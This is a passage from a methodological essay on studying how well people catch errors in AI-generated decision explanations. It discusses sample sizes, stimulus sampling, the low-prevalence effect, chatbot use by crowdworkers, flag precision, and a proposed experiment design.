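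With only eight people per group, a difference would be significant in an exact test only if at least five more people caught the error in one group than in the other, a gap of 62.5 percentage points. If the true rates were 40 and 60 percent, a study would get a significant result about 7 percent of the time, and the gap it found would be at least three times the real one. *Published estimates of group differences in multisensory integration are inflated*, which concerns how people combine sight and sound, describes this problem as a significance filter. If journals mostly publish significant results, the differences reported in small studies will tend to be too large.

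### What eight experts can still do

A small study is much better for finding problems than for estimating how common they are. If a problem affects a quarter of all experts, there is a 90 percent chance that at least one of eight will run into it. For a problem that affects one in ten, the chance is 57 percent. But if none of the eight runs into a problem, it could still affect as many as 37 percent of experts.

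The eight physicians who rated diagnostic arguments told interviewers what the arguments lacked, which ratings alone would not have revealed. Liedeker and colleagues also regard these answers as representative because the physicians were experts. I doubt this follows. The physicians' expertise is a reason to take their objections seriously, but we can't infer from it how many other doctors share them, especially when all eight came from two hospitals.

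One expert can also show that something is possible. If a nurse finds the wrong attack in the medicine case and explains it correctly, the explanation contains enough information for someone with that training to find it. An experienced nurse who misses it would show that experience doesn't guarantee detection.

Experts are probably most useful before the main experiment. Some of them might object that certain heart medicines work for more than a day, so yesterday's dose affects whether missing today's is dangerous. The researchers would then know that their "wrong attack" was a fair argument, and could rewrite it before hundreds of people read it.

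Researchers who can find only eight experts could ask each of them to judge many explanations. *Power Contours* describes simulations in which statistical power stayed almost constant when fewer participants each completed more trials, provided that the effect ran in the same direction for everyone. *Bioacoustic Field Research*, a guide to experiments that play recorded calls to primates, gives the opposite rule of thumb, that power depends on the number of subjects, not the number of trials with each. Each is partly right, because many judgments would tell us accurately how well these eight experts detect errors, but we could apply the result to other experts only if experts are much alike.

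### Explanations are a sample too

Recruiting more people doesn't help much if they all read the same few explanations. Suppose the only wrong attack in an experiment is the remark about yesterday's dose. With a thousand participants, we could estimate quite precisely how many people catch that remark, but we would learn little about wrong attacks in general, because the next one might be much easier or harder to spot.

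Clark (1973) called a version of this mistake the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. Researchers tested people on a handful of words and then drew conclusions about language in general, without treating those words as a sample. Raaijmakers and colleagues (1999), in *How to deal with "The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy"*, say Clark profoundly influenced how researchers analyse studies of language and memory, though they think many have misunderstood the point. Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, simulated tests that allow for chance differences among people or among words, but not both. In extreme cases, these tests produced false positives at least ten times as often as they should have.

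Yarkoni extends the criticism to psychology as a whole in *The generalizability crisis*. Psychologists routinely treat their participants as a random sample of people, but few do the same for test materials, tasks or laboratories, even when they clearly mean to generalize beyond them. *The Generalizability Crisis Revisited* recounts one of Yarkoni's examples, a replication in which people who had described a criminal seen on camera were worse at recognizing him later. The effect was significant, but Yarkoni argues that this doesn't show it is general, because the analysis also needed to treat the materials and testing sites as samples. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* makes the point with an analogy from brain imaging. Many researchers are comfortable comparing five very different pictures with five others, though most would distrust the same comparison between people.

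As an invented example, suppose people catch wrong attacks 50 percent of the time on average, but the rate varies between explanations with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. If N people each read one of K explanations, the margin of error for the average detection rate is about 1.96√(0.04/K + 0.21/N), where 0.04 is the variance between explanations and 0.21 is the variance of a single yes-or-no answer about a given explanation.

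| Participants | Explanations with a wrong attack | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 4 | ±22 points |
| 800 | 4 | ±20 points |
| 80 | 40 | ±12 points |
| 800 | 40 | ±7 points |

A study that uses only four explanations would have a margin of error of nearly 20 points even with a million participants. Eighty people who read 40 explanations between them give a better estimate than 800 people who all read the same four.

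Some of the larger experiments in this area have this weakness. Petrović and colleagues recruited 1,048 people to test whether graphs help, but used only two sets of arguments, one about rain and one about water. *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025), the moral-verdict study, is much stronger in this respect because it used 400 scenarios. Each scenario had only one kind of error, so comparing omissions with contradictions also means comparing different scenarios. But with about 100 scenarios for each kind, differences in difficulty should mostly average out and are unlikely to explain a gap of 30 points.

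The number of explanations a study needs depends on how much they vary. For reaction-time experiments, Brysbaert and Stevens (2018), in *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models*, recommend at least 1,600 observations per condition, for example 40 people who each respond to 40 items. This is at best a starting point for studies that collect yes-or-no answers, which carry less information than reaction times. Studies with more materials still need many participants. In the simulations of sight and sound, detecting a difference of 10 percentage points took 450 participants with one stimulus and 205 with sixteen.

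### Expecting errors

Laboratory studies can make people look better at catching errors than they would be outside the lab. Park and colleagues describe their yes-or-no question as a measure of spontaneous scrutiny, but asking it alerted participants that there might be an error.

Errors are also unusually common in experimental materials. Half of the news comments in Nahar and colleagues' study were fallacious, as were seven of the ten statements that Kutepova and Al-Khatib used. Participants who keep finding errors will expect more.

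Research on visual search suggests that people miss more targets when targets are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, point out that laboratory searches typically contain a target half the time, while routine mammograms show cancer about 0.3 percent of the time. They asked people to look for tools in images that resembled X-rayed luggage. People missed 7 percent of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30 percent when only one image in a hundred did. Radiologists, airport screeners and drivers show the same effect, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*.

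Telling people how rare the target is doesn't solve the problem. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analyses an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and healthy. When 10 percent of the cells were cancerous, students missed an average of 51.1 percent of the cancerous cells, although they had been told the proportion. *Manipulating Processing Biases to Mitigate the Low Prevalence Effect* (Celani and Guevara Pinto, 2024) notes that explicit warnings about the low prevalence effect had also failed to remove it.

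Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, says that when targets are rare, people usually make fewer correct detections and fewer false alarms, which suggests that they become more reluctant to report a target and give up searching sooner. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) compared searches in which 10 percent of displays had a target with searches in which 50 percent did, and they mainly blame mind wandering. Haste also contributes, since people catch some of their misses when they can correct their last answer.

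A care service might try planting known errors to keep its staff alert. In visual search, planted targets with feedback reduce misses, but mostly for targets of the same kind. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* also reports that only one of seven remedies in an earlier series improved detection, and that this remedy, short bursts of frequent targets with feedback, increased false alarms. Having several kinds of flaw may make detection harder still, because detection of each kind of target depends on how often that kind appears. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014) reports extremely low detection of the rarest kinds. If 5 percent of explanations were flawed and the flaws were of five equally common kinds, a reader would meet each kind about once in a hundred explanations.

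No one seems to have tested whether these findings hold for reading arguments, which is slower than scanning an image and depends more on understanding. Three-quarters of the explanations in the moral-verdict study were flawed, but this can't have inflated its detection rates, because each person read only one explanation and so couldn't learn how common the flaws were.

### Stakes, expertise and chatbots

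Other features of laboratory studies probably lower detection. A daughter reading about her own father has a reason to check the claim about the tablet and may know what he takes, while a crowdworker has no such reason or knowledge. Small payments may not make up for this. Beck and colleagues found that a bonus of 75 pence made no meaningful difference. Laboratory studies may therefore underestimate what interested and knowledgeable readers would catch. Forewarning and frequent errors bias the results in the other direction, and we have no reason to assume that these biases cancel out.

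Some crowdworkers may also be asking a chatbot for the answers, but the best evidence so far is fairly reassuring about one platform, Prolific. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 weekly users with their 712,930 Prolific submissions, across more than 127,000 studies. About 68 percent of these workers had used ChatGPT for a study at least once, but they had done so in only 1 percent of their submissions. Five percent of the workers accounted for 64 percent of the cases. The true figure may be higher, because Sehgal and colleagues could not see whether people used other chatbots.

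AI use appears to be much more common on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), an older platform, than on Prolific. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) gave the same five-minute survey to 50 people on Prolific and 49 on MTurk. They flagged people who had copied the questions and pasted in answers, or who admitted using AI. This applied to 8 percent of the Prolific group and 83.7 percent of the MTurk group. Xu and Malkin could not confirm who had used AI, and about 41 percent of the MTurk group had closely related internet addresses, so some of these accounts may have been coordinated.

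This matters because Park and colleagues recruited all 800 of their participants on MTurk. Detection rates held up when they excluded the fastest responses, but this may not have removed participants who used AI, because those whom Xu and Malkin suspected of using it took, if anything, longer than other people.

The results limit how much careless answering there could have been. Participants who ignored the explanation and chose yes or no at random would have flagged a clean explanation half the time. Only 15.5 percent of participants flagged one, so at most about 31 percent of answers could have been random. When the clean explanation came with a correct verdict, 4 percent flagged it, which lowers the limit to about 8 percent, but that group was small.

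This calculation would not reveal participants who always answered no or who copied a chatbot's answer. Park and colleagues found that people and AI models both had the most trouble with omissions. That similarity would be less interesting if some of the people had consulted models. Nothing in the paper shows that they did, but the experiment needs to be repeated with participants researchers can observe.

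### How often would a flag be right?

Suppose, despite these doubts, that the study's rates for omissions hold elsewhere, so that readers flag 39.4 percent of explanations with an omission and 15.5 percent of clean ones. Whether an organization should trust a flag also depends on how many explanations are flawed. If that share is π, the share of flags that are right is

π × detection rate ÷ [π × detection rate + (1 − π) × false-alarm rate]

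The table applies this formula to 1,000 explanations, each with one reader.

| Share of explanations that are flawed | Flawed and flagged | Clean and flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 197 | 78 | 72% |
| 23% | 91 | 119 | 43% |
| 5% | 20 | 147 | 12% |
| 1% | 4 | 153 | 3% |

Readers are equally good at detecting flaws in every row. When half of the explanations are flawed, a care service that investigates every flag will find that most are correct. When 5 percent are flawed, it will investigate 167 flags and find 20 omissions, which is 12 percent of the flags, and readers will have missed another 30. That percentage could be anywhere from about 8 to 20, given the confidence intervals that Park and colleagues report for the two rates.

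Software detectors have the same problem. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) compares detectors of AI-generated images. If 1 percent of images were AI-generated, 57 percent of one detector's alerts would be correct, compared with only 13 percent for a combination of detectors. This is because the combination raised 9.4 times as many false alarms.

If rare errors make readers more reluctant to object, the rates at which they flag flawed and clean explanations will both fall. Suppose readers still distinguish flawed from clean explanations as well as before, with a d-prime of 0.75, but flag only 5 percent of clean ones. They would then catch about 18 percent of omissions. If 5 percent of explanations were flawed, 16 percent of their flags would be correct. That is slightly higher than when they flagged more readily, but they would miss many more errors.

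Asking several readers and following the majority has a similar effect. If each of three readers independently catches an error with probability p, the majority catches it with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p), which is lower than p whenever p is below one half. Epping and colleagues use this formula to explain why majority votes missed more of the rare cancerous cells than individual students did. With three readers, detection of omissions would fall from 39 to 34 percent, and false alarms from 15.5 to about 6 percent. An organization that mainly wants to avoid missing errors should therefore investigate when any reader objects, and accept the extra false alarms.

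It is unclear how common flawed explanations are, and the rate may vary a lot. Park and colleagues collected unedited explanations from the six AI models whose error detection they had tested, and used one of the six to check them all. They report omissions in roughly 56 to 68 percent of the explanations, depending on the model. But they also give an overall error rate of 23 percent for one of those models, which is hard to reconcile with that range. Some of the omissions may also have been steps too obvious to state. If serious omissions are that common, most flags will be right, and flawed explanations that nobody flags will be the bigger concern.

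### A design for a stronger study

A stronger study would need enough explanations to represent each kind of error, and at least some participants who rarely see an error. Researchers could write 60 cases like the medicine case, each with a folder of records and a written policy that ranks the relevant values. Each case would have one sound explanation and five flawed ones, each with a different error: a false premise, a wrong attack, a value priority that breaks the policy, a missing step in support of the verdict, or a missing argument against it. A small group of experts would check all 360 explanations before participants saw them.

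Each participant would read one version of each of 20 cases. Most would see one flawed explanation, and a smaller group would see ten.

| | Rare errors | Common errors |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 500 | 100 |
| Flawed explanations per person | 1 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Readings of each kind of error | 100 | 200 |
| Readings of clean explanations | 9,500 | 1,000 |

If every reading were independent, these numbers would give about 90 percent power to distinguish a 40 percent detection rate from a 60 percent one for any single kind of error. Readings by the same person or of the same case are not independent, so the researchers should run a pilot and simulate the experiment from its results before choosing final numbers. The rare-error group has to be large because each member has only one chance to detect an error.

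The researchers would not mention errors at first. Participants would act as reviewers who approve each decision or send it back with a reason, and the software would record whether they opened the folder. After all 20 cases, the researchers would say that some explanations might be flawed, show each participant four of them again, including a flawed one, and ask for the probability that each contained an error. Comparing the two stages would show how much the warning helps, but rereading would help too, so some participants should reread the explanations without the warning. Asking for probabilities is worthwhile because Epping and colleagues found that people missed rare cases less often when they gave probabilities than when they answered yes or no.

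A correction task would come next. The researchers would point out the error to all participants and ask them to repair the explanation by changing an argument, an attack or the ranking of values. Graders who did not know which participants had caught the error would judge whether the repair addressed the flaw and whether the new verdict followed from the repaired explanation.

To find out whether people can correct an error, a study should directly ask them to correct it. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts rated teaching videos, saw an AI system's ratings and could then revise their own. They agreed less with the system's planted errors than with its correct outputs, but revised only 21 percent of their ratings after a planted error and 17 percent after a correct output. The paper treats this as a gap between noticing an error and acting on it. But experts who think the system is wrong have no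 reason to change their own ratings if those were already right, so the revisions don't show whether the experts could have corrected the system.

The researchers could give participants a stake in their answers by deducting more pay for approving a flawed decision than for challenging a sound one. They could also let people bid part of their pay for the assistant's help with another case, much as *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) uses bids to measure how much errors discourage people from using an AI tool. About thirty nurses should complete the version with common errors, since each would then have ten chances to detect a flaw.

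Researchers should ask participants not to use AI, and the software should record pasted text. Someone could still read an explanation to a chatbot on a phone without being detected, so perhaps 60 people should complete the same tasks in a supervised room. If their results differ much from the online participants' results, the researchers should rely on the supervised group and recruit more people for it.

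The researchers should preregister the study by publishing their hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting data. The plan should specify the smallest difference that would matter in practice, the rules for excluding participants, and an analysis that treats both people and cases as samples. It should also specify how to count real flaws that participants find in explanations thought to have none. Participants will probably find some, because they can check the records and the study includes 9,500 readings.
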